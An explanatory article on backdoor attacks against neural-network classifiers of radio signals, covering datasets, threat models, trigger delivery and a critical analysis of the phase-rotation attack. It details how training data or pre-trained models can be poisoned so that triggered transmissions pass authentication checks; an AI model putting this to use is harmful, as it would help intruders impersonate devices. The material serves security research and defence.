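# Backdoor (Trojan) attacks on machine-learning classifiers of wireless signals

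## Radio signal classifiers and what a backdoor in one is

A backdoor attack on a radio signal classifier tampers with a neural network during training. The finished network works normally on ordinary signals, but when a signal carries a particular change that the attacker has chosen, the network gives the label the attacker wants, whatever the signal really is. Security researchers also call such a backdoor a Trojan. Engineers use these classifiers to identify the type of a transmission or the device that sent it, so a backdoor can let an unwelcome transmitter pass for a permitted one. The idea began in image recognition in 2017 and reached radio in 2019.

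### How a receiver records a signal

A transmitter sends data by changing the amplitude, phase or frequency of a radio wave. The receiver measures the wave at regular instants and compares it with two reference waves at the carrier frequency, a cosine and a sine. For each instant, this gives a pair of numbers, the in-phase part (I) and the quadrature part (Q). Each pair is called an I/Q sample and can be written as one complex number, I + jQ. A network usually takes a recording of 128 samples as a grid of two rows and 128 columns.

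A constellation diagram plots I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis. With one sample per transmitted symbol, each position the transmitter uses shows up as a point. The modulation scheme BPSK has two points on opposite sides of the centre, QPSK has four and 8PSK has eight. In all three schemes, the points are the same distance from the centre, so only the phase carries data. 16QAM has sixteen points in a square grid and varies the amplitude as well.

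The signal changes on its way to the receiver. *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks* (O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy, 2016) starts with the simplest description of this change, r(t) = c·s(t) + n(t), where r is the received signal, s is the transmitted signal, c is a constant gain or loss and n is random noise. The noise spreads each constellation point into a cloud. Engineers measure how strong the noise is relative to the signal with the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the signal's power divided by the noise's power, expressed in decibels. At 0 dB the two powers are equal, at 18 dB the signal has about 63 times the power of the noise, and at −20 dB the noise has 100 times the power of the signal.

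Real channels distort the signal as well as adding noise. The oscillators in the transmitter and receiver are never exactly synchronized, so the constellation arrives rotated by an unknown angle. If their frequencies differ slightly, it keeps rotating during the recording. The sampling clocks also drift, which stretches or compresses the signal in time. Buildings and vehicles reflect the wave, and the delayed copies reinforce or cancel one another at the antenna, an effect called multipath fading.

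The unknown phase matters more for backdoors than the other effects. Rotating a constellation by an angle θ means multiplying every sample by e^(jθ), which does not change the signal's power. Such rotations are common in received signals, and it is hard to tell from a short recording whether the channel caused one or someone added it deliberately.

### The two tasks and who relies on them

According to *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Real-World ACARS and ADS-B Radio Signal Classification* (2019), deep-learning research on radio signals has concentrated on modulation classification and RF fingerprinting.

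A modulation classifier identifies the modulation scheme of a received signal. One use is dynamic spectrum access, in which a radio looks for free frequencies and has to know who else is transmitting nearby. O'Shea and West (2016), in *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, also list enforcing spectrum rules, and O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017), in *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, list interference monitoring, fault detection and defence. Engineers used to design the statistical features for these classifiers by hand. Neural networks replaced many of these hand-designed features because the networks learn from raw I/Q samples and handle weak signals better. In O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy's 2016 experiments, the best network had a 2.5 to 5 dB advantage over the hand-designed features at low SNR.

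RF fingerprinting identifies which individual transmitter sent a signal. Even radios of the same make and model differ slightly because their analogue parts do. Sankhe, Belgiovine and colleagues (2018), in *ORACLE*, explain one such difference, I/Q imbalance. The transmitter's I and Q paths should have equal gain and be exactly 90 degrees apart, but in practice both are slightly off. A signal s leaves the antenna as μs + νs*, where s* is the complex conjugate of s and the small factor ν adds a faint mirror image of the signal. The values of μ and ν depend on the hardware, and a network can learn to recognise them.

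Identifying radios by their hardware flaws is useful for security because the flaws are much harder to copy than a network address, which anyone can fake in software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the ORACLE work. *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) describes a civilian version in which a 5G base station checks a device's signal before granting it network resources. A wrong label can let an unauthorised device onto the network. The paper also describes a related use in the American CBRS band (3550 to 3700 MHz), where commercial systems must clear a channel once a sensor detects radar on it. In that case, a wrong label can leave a 5G transmitter operating on the same channel as a radar.

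### The datasets and the network behind most results

Most published backdoor results for radio rely on a few public datasets, and it matters whether the signals in those datasets were ever transmitted over the air.

O'Shea and West used GNU Radio, a free software-radio toolkit, to generate the signals in RML2016.10a. They modulated a podcast episode for the analogue modulations and the works of Shakespeare for the digital ones. They passed the modulated signals through a simulated channel with clock drift, frequency drift, fading and noise, then cut out stretches of 128 samples and scaled each to the same energy. The dataset covers 11 modulations at 20 SNR levels, from −20 to 18 dB in steps of 2 dB. *Data Augmentation for Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classification* (2019) reports 1,000 examples for each modulation at each SNR, or 220,000 in all.

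The 2018 RadioML set is larger and has 24 modulations, including dense schemes such as 256QAM that are hard to tell apart. Each example is 1,024 samples long. O'Shea, Roy and Clancy simulated the channels for some of the data and recorded the rest by sending clean signals across a laboratory from one software-defined radio to another in the 900 MHz band. They call that indoor channel relatively benign, so even the recorded examples poorly represent conditions on a street or in a moving vehicle.

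ORACLE, the usual set for fingerprinting, consists of recordings. GENESYS Lab's *Datasets for RF Fingerprinting of Bit-similar USRP X310 Radios* describes 16 software-defined radios of one model sending Wi-Fi frames with identical address fields to a single receiver. The distance ran from 2 to 62 feet in steps of 6, and the laboratory collected over 20 million samples per radio. (A second part of the release holds signals sent over a cable, with I/Q imbalance added deliberately.)

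Fingerprinting is less reliable than its highest reported accuracy suggests. Sankhe and colleagues identified the 16 radios with 98.6% accuracy in one location and 87.13% in another. They traced the errors to pairs of radios whose signals had come through similar channels, because the network had been using the channel as well as the hardware to tell the devices apart. Nobody had attacked this model, but it had learned whatever regularity went with the labels, and a backdoor depends on that tendency.

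All three datasets are old. DeepSig, the company that distributes the RadioML data, keeps it available for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to make new datasets from real signals. Newer collections exist, such as the large synthetic set *CSRD2025* (2025), but the older ones are still used. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026), for example, trains on ORACLE. A backdoor attack shown to work only on RML2016.10a has been tested over a simulated channel but not in harsher conditions.

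VT-CNN2, the network that goes with RML2016.10a, is a small convolutional network, which slides short filters along its input to find local patterns. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy describe its design under the name CNN2. A first layer of 256 filters detects patterns in I and Q separately, a second layer of 80 filters combines the two, and a layer of 256 units feeds the final layer, which has one output per modulation. The outputs of the inner units for a given signal are its activations. Most methods for detecting backdoors examine the activations of the last hidden layer, here the 256 units.

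VT-CNN2 is a modest baseline, since O'Shea and West tuned it for an earlier version of the data and not for RML2016.10a. The 87.4% accuracy that O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy report is also for an earlier version, and it is averaged over all SNR levels. At −6 dB, the four classifiers they compared were all about 50% accurate, give or take 20 points. Some errors persist even at 18 dB because the signals themselves can be ambiguous. A short stretch of 8PSK may contain only points that QPSK also uses, and two of the analogue modulations look the same when the podcast speaker is silent. An operator of such a classifier therefore expects some wrong labels and may not notice a few more caused by an attacker.

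### From a sticker on a stop sign to a turned constellation

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the backdoor in its present form. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network, tests it on held-out examples, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. They asked whether a dishonest trainer could pass that test and still keep control of the model.

Their best-known experiment used photographs of American stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to training pictures of stop signs, changed the label to "speed limit" and trained the network on these pictures together with the untouched ones. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. On pictures without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only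 on the untouched pictures. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A customer who looked only at average accuracy would have accepted this model, though the results for single classes were slightly more likely to reveal the attack. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% when the sticker was a picture of a bomb. An average can hide a loss of that size, so a buyer should ask for the accuracy of each class.

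Gu and colleagues also examined the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign networks and found groups of units that became active only when the sticker was in the picture. These activations are evidence of the backdoor, but an inspector without a picture of the sticker has no direct way to produce them.

Two years later, *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) applied the idea to radio, replacing the sticker with a rotation of the signal's phase. If a receiver admits only 8PSK transmissions, an attacker can add 16QAM recordings to the training data, each rotated by a fixed angle and labelled 8PSK. When the attacker later transmits 16QAM rotated by the same angle, the classifier labels it 8PSK and the receiver admits it. This trigger is harder to notice than a yellow square because a small rotation of I/Q samples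 looks like an ordinary channel effect, and checking thousands of recordings for it by eye is impractical.

### The terms and the measurements

The trigger is the change to the input that activates the backdoor, here the yellow square or the rotation. The target label is the label the attacker wants the classifier to assign to inputs with the trigger, here "speed limit" for the yellow square and 8PSK for the rotation.

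The poisoning ratio is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, measured within one class or across the whole training set. Suppose a classifier is trained on half of RML2016.10a, as in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018), and that this half contains 10,000 examples of each modulation. An attacker who alters 1,000 of the 16QAM examples has poisoned 10% of that class but only 0.9% of all 110,000 training examples, so the second figure makes the same attack sound much stealthier.

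Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered signals that the finished model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered signals from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label. Signals from the target class are excluded because a working classifier would give them that label anyway.

Suppose an inspector tests two models, one honestly trained and one backdoored, on 1,000 untriggered signals drawn from all 11 modulations. Each model classifies 850 correctly, so both have a clean accuracy of 85% and the inspector cannot tell from this test which one is backdoored. Someone who knows the trigger then applies it to 1,000 signals from the ten modulations other than the target. The backdoored model gives 950 of them the target label, an attack success rate of 95%. The inspector has no triggered signals and so cannot measure this rate.

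Backdoor attacks are easy to confuse with two other attacks. Ordinary poisoning corrupts the training data to lower the model's accuracy on clean signals generally, which a routine test may detect. An adversarial example requires no access to training. The attacker alters an input at test time so that a model trained on clean data misclassifies it.

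## The threat model: who can poison the training and who can send the trigger

A backdoor attacker has to act twice, once during training and again when the classifier is in use. In the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning published by NIST (2025), the American standards institute, backdoors are the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the test data. Blocking either step stops the attack.

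A threat model sets out who might attack a system and what they are able to do. For a radio classifier, it should answer four questions:

- What does the attacker want?
- What can they touch during training?
- What do they know about the model?
- How will they deliver the trigger later?

Who can send the trigger matters more in radio than in image recognition. An attacker can upload any picture to an online image service, but as Sagduyu and colleagues point out, a radio attacker usually cannot write to the classifier's input. They can only add a transmission to whatever else is on the air, and the channel distorts that transmission. They also cannot see the classifier's label and have to guess it from how the network behaves afterwards.

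### What the attacker wants

NIST recognises three kinds of attacker goal. An availability breakdown stops others from using a system reliably, an integrity violation makes the system give outputs that suit the attacker, and a privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data. A backdoor is an integrity violation, although on a radio receiver the wrong output can also interrupt service.

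The first published radio backdoor, the phase rotation, let an attacker past an authentication check. The equivalent attack on RF fingerprinting is impersonation. In *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues describe an intruder whose signal the receiver mistakes for an authorised device's. They also describe the reverse, where the trigger makes the receiver mistake a legitimate device for another and refuse its requests. According to Sagduyu and colleagues, an intruder who gets past the fingerprint check in a 5G network could use up the capacity the operator has reserved for a particular service.

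Other attackers only want to disrupt communication. If a receiver gives every signal the same modulation label, it demodulates most of them wrongly, and communication fails or slows down. A jammer can do the same without access to training. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe earlier adversarial attacks on radio systems as stealthier than jamming and less energy-intensive, and a weak trigger might have the same advantages. A claim that a backdoor disrupts a receiver is still incomplete without a comparison with a jammer of equal power.

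A communicator could in principle use a backdoor to defend against an eavesdropper. The eavesdropper may rely on a modulation classifier to work out how to demodulate an intercepted signal, and a wrong label spoils the interception. Sagduyu and colleagues list eavesdroppers among the targets of evasion attacks, which use adversarial examples instead of backdoors. Sending a backdoor's trigger would be easy, since the communicator controls the transmitted signal and a friendly receiver that knows the rotation angle can undo the rotation. Planting the backdoor would be much harder, because the communicator would have to get poisoned examples into the eavesdropper's training data, probably through a public dataset, without knowing whether the eavesdropper uses it. The same dataset would also plant the backdoor in every other classifier trained on it, including friendly ones.

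### Where an attacker can get into the training

The threat model should specify, for each entry point, whether the attacker can change labels as well as signals. NIST treats label control separately because ordinary poisoning assumes it and clean-label poisoning does not. In radio, the person who labels the signals is often not the person who makes them.

The publisher of a training dataset can poison it, as can anyone who hosts an altered copy or breaks into the server. Any of them can change labels, but an inspector could notice the wrong ones. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023) avoids this by leaving the labels unchanged. In its scenario, the receiver's owner trains on an open dataset to which the attacker has added slightly disturbed BPSK recordings, still labelled BPSK. Comparing checksums will reveal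 an altered copy of a dataset, but not changes the publisher made to the original.

Private data is similarly exposed if it is stored on someone else's computers. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues consider a user who uploads recordings of devices to cloud storage, where an intruder adds triggers to some of them. The user then chooses a network and trains it normally. In their experiments, the intruder altered 10% of the whole training set. For a collection the size of their ORACLE subset, which has 128,000 examples, the intruder would have to change thousands of recordings without anyone noticing.

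**Crowdsourced and over-the-air collection.** A volunteer who contributes a recording normally labels it too, so they can add a trigger and a false label together. Over-the-air collection gives an attacker less control over labels. Anyone within range can transmit while the collector is recording, and Davaslioglu and Sagduyu cite earlier work in which an attacker jammed a radio's sensing periods to spoil its training data. But the collector assigns the labels, unless they rely on the transmitting party to declare the modulation or the device, in which case a dishonest party can mislabel whole recordings.

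Tang and colleagues consider outsourced training, in which a developer who lacks computing power sends the recordings and the network design to a commercial training service. The attacker is an employee of that service who wants to harm the customer. The employee can read all the data, add triggers, and set the batch size, the number of training rounds and the loss function, which is the formula that training tries to minimise. The employee also changes labels in one version of the attack but cannot in the other. As in BadNets, the developer accepts the returned model because it passes a test on clean data.

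Training a model in-house removes the risk from an outside provider's employees, but not the risk from compromised code. NIST lists control of source code as an attacker capability and gives third-party libraries, which are often open source, as an example of what an attacker might modify. An attacker who tampers with a training library may be able to plant a backdoor even if the developer never sends the data anywhere.

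Many developers download a pre-trained network, which has already learned general features from unlabelled signals, and train a small classifier on top of it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting*, describe an attacker who takes a clean pre-trained network, retrains it with a backdoor and republishes it as an improved version. They chose retraining because building a poisoned network from scratch would cost too much. The attacker never sees the victim's recordings or labels and cannot influence the later training. The attacker also cannot choose a target device, not knowing which devices the classifier will cover, and so plants several triggers that push the network's output in different directions, hoping each will make the classifier identify a different device.

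Davaslioglu and Sagduyu point out that a classifier may run on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, and that an attacker could alter its code during manufacture. The attacker could be the manufacturer or a supplier. This attack doesn't require altering any labels, because it changes the classifier itself rather than its training examples.

In federated learning, many parties train one model together. Each party trains on its own data and sends model updates to a server, which combines them. Any party can add triggers to its own recordings and change their labels, or can send altered updates directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. The server's operator receives only the updates, so they can't inspect the recordings or labels. In their work on cloud-stored data, Zhao and colleagues cite a backdoor attack on distributed training for wireless traffic prediction, which forecasts how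 busy a network will be. Forecasting traffic differs from classifying signals, so that result does not show how well the attack would work on a modulation classifier.

### What the attacker knows about the model

NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, the network's design and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the design but not the trained weights, or have data similar to the training data.

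An attacker often needs little knowledge of the model to plant a backdoor. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu assume that the attacker does not know the model, since the rotation used as the trigger is the same whatever network later learns it. In their cloud scenario, Zhao and colleagues rule out access to gradients (which show how each input sample affects the network's error), because the operator of a security system would be unlikely to expose them. Their attacker trains a simple substitute network on the stolen portion of the data and uses it to decide where in the signal to put the trigger. They expect the same position to work on the target network because a fingerprint comes from the device, not from the network that recognises it.

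Huang and colleagues' attacker needs a pre-trained VT-CNN2 or a similar network, because the method adjusts each poisoned example until that network responds to it as it would to a signal with the trigger. In Tang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker is an employee who carries out the training and so knows everything about it.

Some attacks require more knowledge than their descriptions suggest. *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) calls its scenario black-box, but the attacker has the training dataset, which makes it grey-box under NIST's definitions. The attacker also repeatedly replaces parts of a signal and checks the classifier's output to find the part that affects it most. This must happen before the poisoned training begins, so the attacker needs an earlier version of the classifier or a substitute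 trained on the same data.

Someone assessing a classifier should not count on secrecy to protect it. The RadioML data and the design of VT-CNN2 are public, so an attacker can train a close copy. NIST gives a general reason for assuming a white-box attacker, which is that doing so tests a system against the worst case.

### How the trigger reaches the classifier

The simplest way to deliver a trigger is to transmit the whole signal. If x is the attacker's ordinary signal and θ the rotation angle, the attacker sends e^(jθ)x. A channel with gain h and noise n turns this into

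y = h·e^(jθ)·x + n.

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu do not require the attacker to know h. The attacker needs only a radio within range, so this is the most plausible way to deliver the trigger. It suits anyone who wants to pass an authentication check or impersonate a device, because they have their own signal to disguise.

Disrupting other people's communications requires something different. The attacker has to add a trigger t to a signal s that someone else is sending, and the two travel by separate paths. With gain h for the legitimate sender and g for the attacker, the receiver records

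y = h·s + g·t + n.

Huang and colleagues use this form of delivery, but they write the result as the received signal plus t, which assumes that g equals 1. In practice, g changes the trigger's strength and phase. To compensate, the attacker would have to send t/g, but they cannot easily measure g because they do not have the receiver's recordings. A phase shift of 60 degrees alone makes the difference between the received trigger and the intended one as large as the trigger itself. Huang and colleagues do place the trigger at random positions in the signal, so exact timing may matter less. Only a test with a separate channel for the attacker can show whether the backdoor would still work.

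Rotating someone else's signal s by an angle θ is even harder. The attacker would have to transmit (e^(jθ) − 1)·s, adjusted for the channel. For a 10-degree rotation, this takes only about 3% of the signal's power, but the required transmission changes with every sample of s, so the attacker must know in advance what the other party will send.

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, also have the attacker transmit a trigger on top of a legitimate signal. The trigger imitates distortion from a transmitter's power amplifier. They cite Davaslioglu and Sagduyu to show that fading does not harm the trigger. But in that work, the rotation trigger was part of the attacker's own signal and passed through the same channel, so the result does not cover a trigger that arrives separately. Salmi and Bogucka's own evidence comes from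 simulation.

An attacker can avoid the channel by compromising the receiver. Tang and colleagues suggest luring the user of a software-defined radio into installing malware that writes the trigger into the recorded I/Q samples, so the network receives exactly the trigger it learned. The same paper also describes an attacker who has compromised the transmitter. An assessor should treat these as separate threats, because the channel can distort a trigger added at the transmitter.

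The table sets out the choices in each attack.

| Attack | Aim | Entry point | Labels | Knowledge of the model | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davaslioglu and Sagduyu | Pass an authentication check | Training data | Changed | None | Attacker transmits the whole signal |
| Huang and colleagues | Mislead a receiver | Public dataset | Unchanged | A pre-trained VT-CNN2 | Attacker adds a transmission to another signal |
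| Tang and colleagues | Disruption or impersonation | Outsourced training | Changed in one version, unchanged in the other | Full | Malware on the receiver, or a compromised transmitter |
| Zhao and colleagues, cloud data | Make any device look like a chosen one | Stored training data | Unspecified | None; uses a substitute network | Attacker submits samples that contain the trigger |
| Zhao and colleagues, pre-trained models | Misidentify devices | Republished model | No access | Full for the pre-trained part, none for the final classifier | Trigger in the I/Q samples |
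| Salmi and Bogucka, amplifier trigger | Disrupt a receiver | Signals before transmission | Changed | None for the trigger; probes the amplifier | Attacker adds a transmission to another signal |
| Salmi and Bogucka, explanation-guided trigger | Mislead a receiver | Signals before transmission | Changed | Training data and model outputs | Trigger in the signal before transmission |

### Where the assumptions are weak

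Salmi and Bogucka call both of their attacks physical because the attacker alters signals before transmission instead of editing the finished dataset. Their paper on amplifier distortion gives three reasons for preferring this: an intruder editing a stored dataset has to get past security monitoring, the owner may notice suspicious activity and restore a clean copy, and the data may no longer be stored as raw samples. These are good reasons to doubt attacks on stored data, but they also apply to the labels. The amplifier attack still requires changed labels, and the paper does not explain how someone without access to the dataset would change them.

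The classifier in that paper labels each sample of a signal separately, and the attacker relabels only the samples whose amplitude is close to the amplifier's limit. A false declaration by the transmitting party would not be enough to do this. The attacker needs control of a transmitter during data collection and write access to the labels, which is more than most of the "digital" attackers need.

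In Tang and colleagues' clean-label version, the employee cannot change labels but does control the loss function, and uses it to reward the network for misclassifying the poisoned examples. Leaving the labels intact helps to deceive someone who inspects the dataset, but it does not restrict the attacker much. The result is therefore little evidence about an outsider who can only add correctly labelled recordings to a public collection.

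Tang and colleagues defend the malware assumption by arguing that employees of a training service can reach the model and that users of software-defined radios can be careless about what they install. However, an attacker who can rewrite the samples inside a receiver may not need a backdoor, because they may also be able to rewrite the classifier's answer or replace the model file. The backdoor helps only if the malware can reach the samples but not the classifier, for example because the classifier runs on a separate protected chip, or if the owner regularly checks that the model file has not changed. A backdoor passes that check because it was in the file from the start. The same doubt applies to tampered hardware, since someone who controls the FPGA code can program the wrong answer directly.

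The attacks in the table are research demonstrations on recorded or simulated signals, so evidence of what attackers do in practice has to come from other kinds of classifier. NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. It also cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation methods. These were evasions at test time, so they don't show how common backdoors are, but they suggest that attackers try simple methods first. Anyone building a threat model should therefore check at every step whether a simpler attack would achieve the same thing.

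### A threat model for one receiver

Suppose a factory's wireless gateway admits 40 sensors by their RF fingerprints. The operator recorded and labelled the sensors' signals on site, downloaded a pre-trained network, and trained a small classifier on top of it.

The most likely aim is to get an unauthorised device admitted. The recordings and labels never left the site, so the main entry point is the downloaded network, and the suspects are its publisher and anyone who could have replaced the file. Such an attacker knows the pre-trained part completely but has never seen the sensors' signals, so they cannot tell in advance which sensor a given trigger will imitate. To send the trigger, they need a transmitter within range and the chance to try different triggers until the gateway admits them. The operator can get the network from its original source, and can limit and log failed attempts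 at the gateway.

If the operator sends the recordings to a training company, an employee there can choose the sensor to imitate, change labels and adjust the training until a single trigger works reliably. Limiting failed attempts then gives little protection, because the attacker may need only one attempt. The operator would do better to keep the training in-house or require a second check that does not depend on the classifier, such as a cryptographic key in each sensor.

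## The first published attack, with a phase rotation as trigger

The phase-rotation attack that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu published in 2019 is the simplest radio backdoor to carry out. They reported success rates above 90%, but their result depends on recordings whose carrier phase is not random, and few real radio links have this property.

### Planting and using the trigger

In the version the paper tests, the attacker picks 16QAM training recordings at random, rotates every I/Q sample in them by the same angle θ and relabels them as 8PSK, the target label. After training, the attacker transmits 16QAM with the same rotation.

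The paper writes the rotation as a matrix, G = [cos θ, sin θ; −sin θ, cos θ], where the semicolon separates the two rows. Applied to one I/Q sample, it gives

I′ = I·cos θ + Q·sin θ

Q′ = −I·sin θ + Q·cos θ.

A positive θ rotates the constellation clockwise, which multiplies each sample by e^(−jθ). The attacker can use either direction, as long as it is the same in training and in transmission.

On a 16QAM grid whose points have I and Q values of ±1 and ±3, rotating the point (3, 1) clockwise by 10 degrees moves it off the grid but keeps its squared distance from the centre at 10. The cosine of 10 degrees is 0.985 and the sine is 0.174, so the new I is 3 × 0.985 + 1 × 0.174 = 3.13 and the new Q is −3 × 0.174 + 1 × 0.985 = 0.46.

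Rotating the signal's phase by any angle θ changes neither its power nor its peak-to-average power ratio, a statistic that earlier researchers had used to detect adversarial examples in radio signals. A check of the received SNR would therefore miss the trigger at any θ, though the paper argues that it would miss it because θ is small. An inspector may still catch the false label with the paper's two activation-based detectors or by checking the signal's cumulants (averages of products of its samples).

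### The experiment and its results

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu used the 8PSK and 16QAM recordings from RML2016.10a. They built a convolutional network with seven convolutional layers, compared with two in VT-CNN2. Their network was slightly more accurate on clean data, and they regarded it as harder for an attacker to defeat. They trained on 80% of the recordings, tested on the other 20%, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions.

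The paper defines three accuracies. Let C be a classifier trained on clean data and C* one trained on poisoned data. Let y be a signal received from class L_i, y′ the same signal with the trigger, and L_t the target label. Then:

- The baseline accuracy is Σ p_i·P(C(y) = L_i), the share of clean signals that the clean-trained classifier gets right.
- The clean accuracy is Σ p_i·P(C*(y) = L_i), the same share for the poisoned classifier.
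- The attack success rate is Σ q_i·P(C*(y′) = L_t), where the sum leaves out the target class.

The weights p_i and q_i are the shares of the test signals that come from each class. When only 16QAM is poisoned, the last sum has a single term, the probability that the poisoned classifier labels a rotated 16QAM signal as 8PSK.

At every SNR, the success rate rose with the number of poisoned examples, and 100 were enough to bring it above 90%. Even with 400 poisoned examples, clean accuracy stayed very close to the baseline.

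The paper describes 100 poisoned examples as 10% of all samples, which fits only if the total is the 1,000 recordings of one modulation at one SNR. The 80/20 split leaves 800 of those for training, so the attacker has poisoned 12.5% of the 16QAM training examples at that SNR, or 6.25% of the training examples in both classes combined. Elsewhere the paper equates 48 examples with 6%, which fits a total of 800. By that count, 400 poisoned examples are half of the 16QAM class. It is also unclear whether the rotated recordings replace the originals or are added to them, because the paper describes the procedure both ways.

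A more serious gap is that the text omits the angle behind these figures. It mentions a wide range of angles and describes a small one as sufficient, but doesn't specify how small, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess the trigger's main setting.

The paper's claim that the attack succeeds at all SNRs also needs checking. It reports success above 90% at −20 dB, where noise makes the phase too uncertain for a network to reliably recognise a small rotation. Even if every transmitted symbol is known, the error in measuring the phase is at least about 1/√(2N·SNR) radians, where N is the number of samples and the SNR is a linear ratio. For a 128-sample recording, this is about 1 degree at 10 dB and about 36 degrees at −20 dB.

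The changed labels are a likely explanation. If the noise is so strong that the network cannot tell the two modulations apart, it does best by always choosing the more common label. When 100 relabelled recordings have replaced their originals, the training data contain 900 examples labelled 8PSK and 700 labelled 16QAM, so that label is 8PSK. The network then gives the target label to 100% of triggered signals, even though the trigger has no effect. It also classifies about 50% of clean signals correctly, the same as a clean-trained network that guesses, so the attack does not appear to reduce clean accuracy.

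To rule this out, a tester needs to know how often the poisoned classifier labels *unrotated* 16QAM as 8PSK, and none of the three accuracies measures this separately. At high SNR, though, the clean accuracy is high enough to limit that rate. If a classifier labels 90% of clean signals correctly across two equally common classes, it can mislabel at most 20% of the unrotated 16QAM, so a success rate above 90% must come mainly from the trigger. The evidence for a working backdoor is therefore good where the classifier is accurate on clean signals and weak at the lowest SNRs.

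### Why the trigger needs a phase reference

A receiver that does not correct the carrier phase sees every signal rotated by some unknown angle φ. Ignoring the channel's effect on signal strength, the received signal is e^(jφ)·s + n from an honest 16QAM transmitter and e^(j(φ−θ))·s + n from the attacker. If φ is equally likely to be any angle from 0 to 360 degrees, so is φ − θ. Rotated and unrotated signals then have the same statistics, so no classifier can tell them apart, whatever its training data.

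In that case, the attack success rate equals the error rate on ordinary 16QAM signals, so an attacker facing random phases can't have both a high success rate and a normal clean accuracy. At a 90% success rate, for example, the classifier would get only 10% of ordinary 16QAM signals right. Its clean accuracy over the two classes could then be at most 55%, and a routine test would expose the attack.

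Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's assumption that the attacker can ignore the channel holds only if the channel rotates the attacker's signal by about the same angle as it rotated the training signals. Otherwise the classifier receives a rotation that it has not learned. Synchronizing the oscillators would not guarantee the same angle, because the phase also depends on distance. At 900 MHz the wavelength is about 33 cm, so moving the transmitter 1 cm closer rotates the constellation by about 11 degrees.

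Many receivers first estimate and correct the phase, and the effect on the trigger depends on how they do so. A receiver that estimates the phase from the data symbols finds the orientation of the 16QAM grid and rotates it upright, which removes the attacker's rotation along with the channel's.

A receiver can instead measure the phase from a preamble, a known sequence at the start of a transmission. An attacker could send the preamble unrotated and rotate only the data after it, so the receiver's phase correction would not remove the trigger. This is the most realistic setting for the attack, but it assumes that the receiver knows the sender's preamble, which a modulation classifier monitoring unknown transmitters does not.

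### The carrier phase in RML2016.10a

O'Shea and West list random carrier phase among the effects present in virtually every real over-the-air system, but no part of the channel they simulated for the dataset explicitly gives each recording a random phase. The GNU Radio manual lists no phase offset among the simulated channel's settings. The channel takes a single random seed, and the script that produced the dataset uses the same seed for every run, so every run starts from the same channel.

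The phase isn't completely fixed, because the simulated frequency drifts. The simulation runs at 200,000 samples per second, and at each sample the frequency changes by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.01 Hz. Within one recording of 128 samples, this usually turns the constellation by less than a degree, but the turns add up over a whole run. The accumulated phase has a standard deviation of about 10 degrees after 10,000 samples and more than 200 degrees after 80,000, the length of the longest runs. Since the seed repeats, the drift probably does too, in which case the recordings follow one path of phases instead of spreading evenly over the circle.

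The attack's results are better evidence than these settings that the phases stay close enough together for the trigger to work. At high SNR, the poisoned classifier kept its clean accuracy and still gave rotated signals the target label, which would be impossible if the phases were uniformly random.

Newer data would allow a direct test. The RML22 generation code, an updated version of the code behind RML2016.10a, adds a phase offset to the simulated channel, drawn uniformly from the full circle. The rotation attack should therefore fail on RML22 signals, which *Data-Driven Subsampling in the Presence of an Adversarial Actor*, a 2024 modulation-classification study, uses. A rotation trigger that works on RML2016.10a, still a benchmark in *HFEMCNet* (2026), may work because that dataset lacks the offset.

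### Angles that leave no mark

Even with a perfect phase reference, some rotations are useless as triggers. A clockwise rotation of 90 degrees moves the 16QAM point (3, 1) to (1, −3), which is also a 16QAM point. Every other point also lands on a 16QAM point, because the grid is square. O'Shea and West scrambled the Shakespeare text so that all symbols would be equally likely. A 16QAM signal rotated by 90 degrees is therefore as likely as the original and looks like an ordinary 16QAM signal carrying different data.

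An attacker who chose θ = 90, 180 or 270 degrees would only be mislabelling ordinary 16QAM examples. The network would have no feature to connect with the false label, and rotating a signal later would not change how the network classifies it. For 16QAM, only the remainder after dividing θ by 90 matters, so 100 degrees has the same effect as 10, and 45 degrees moves the constellation as far as possible from its normal position.

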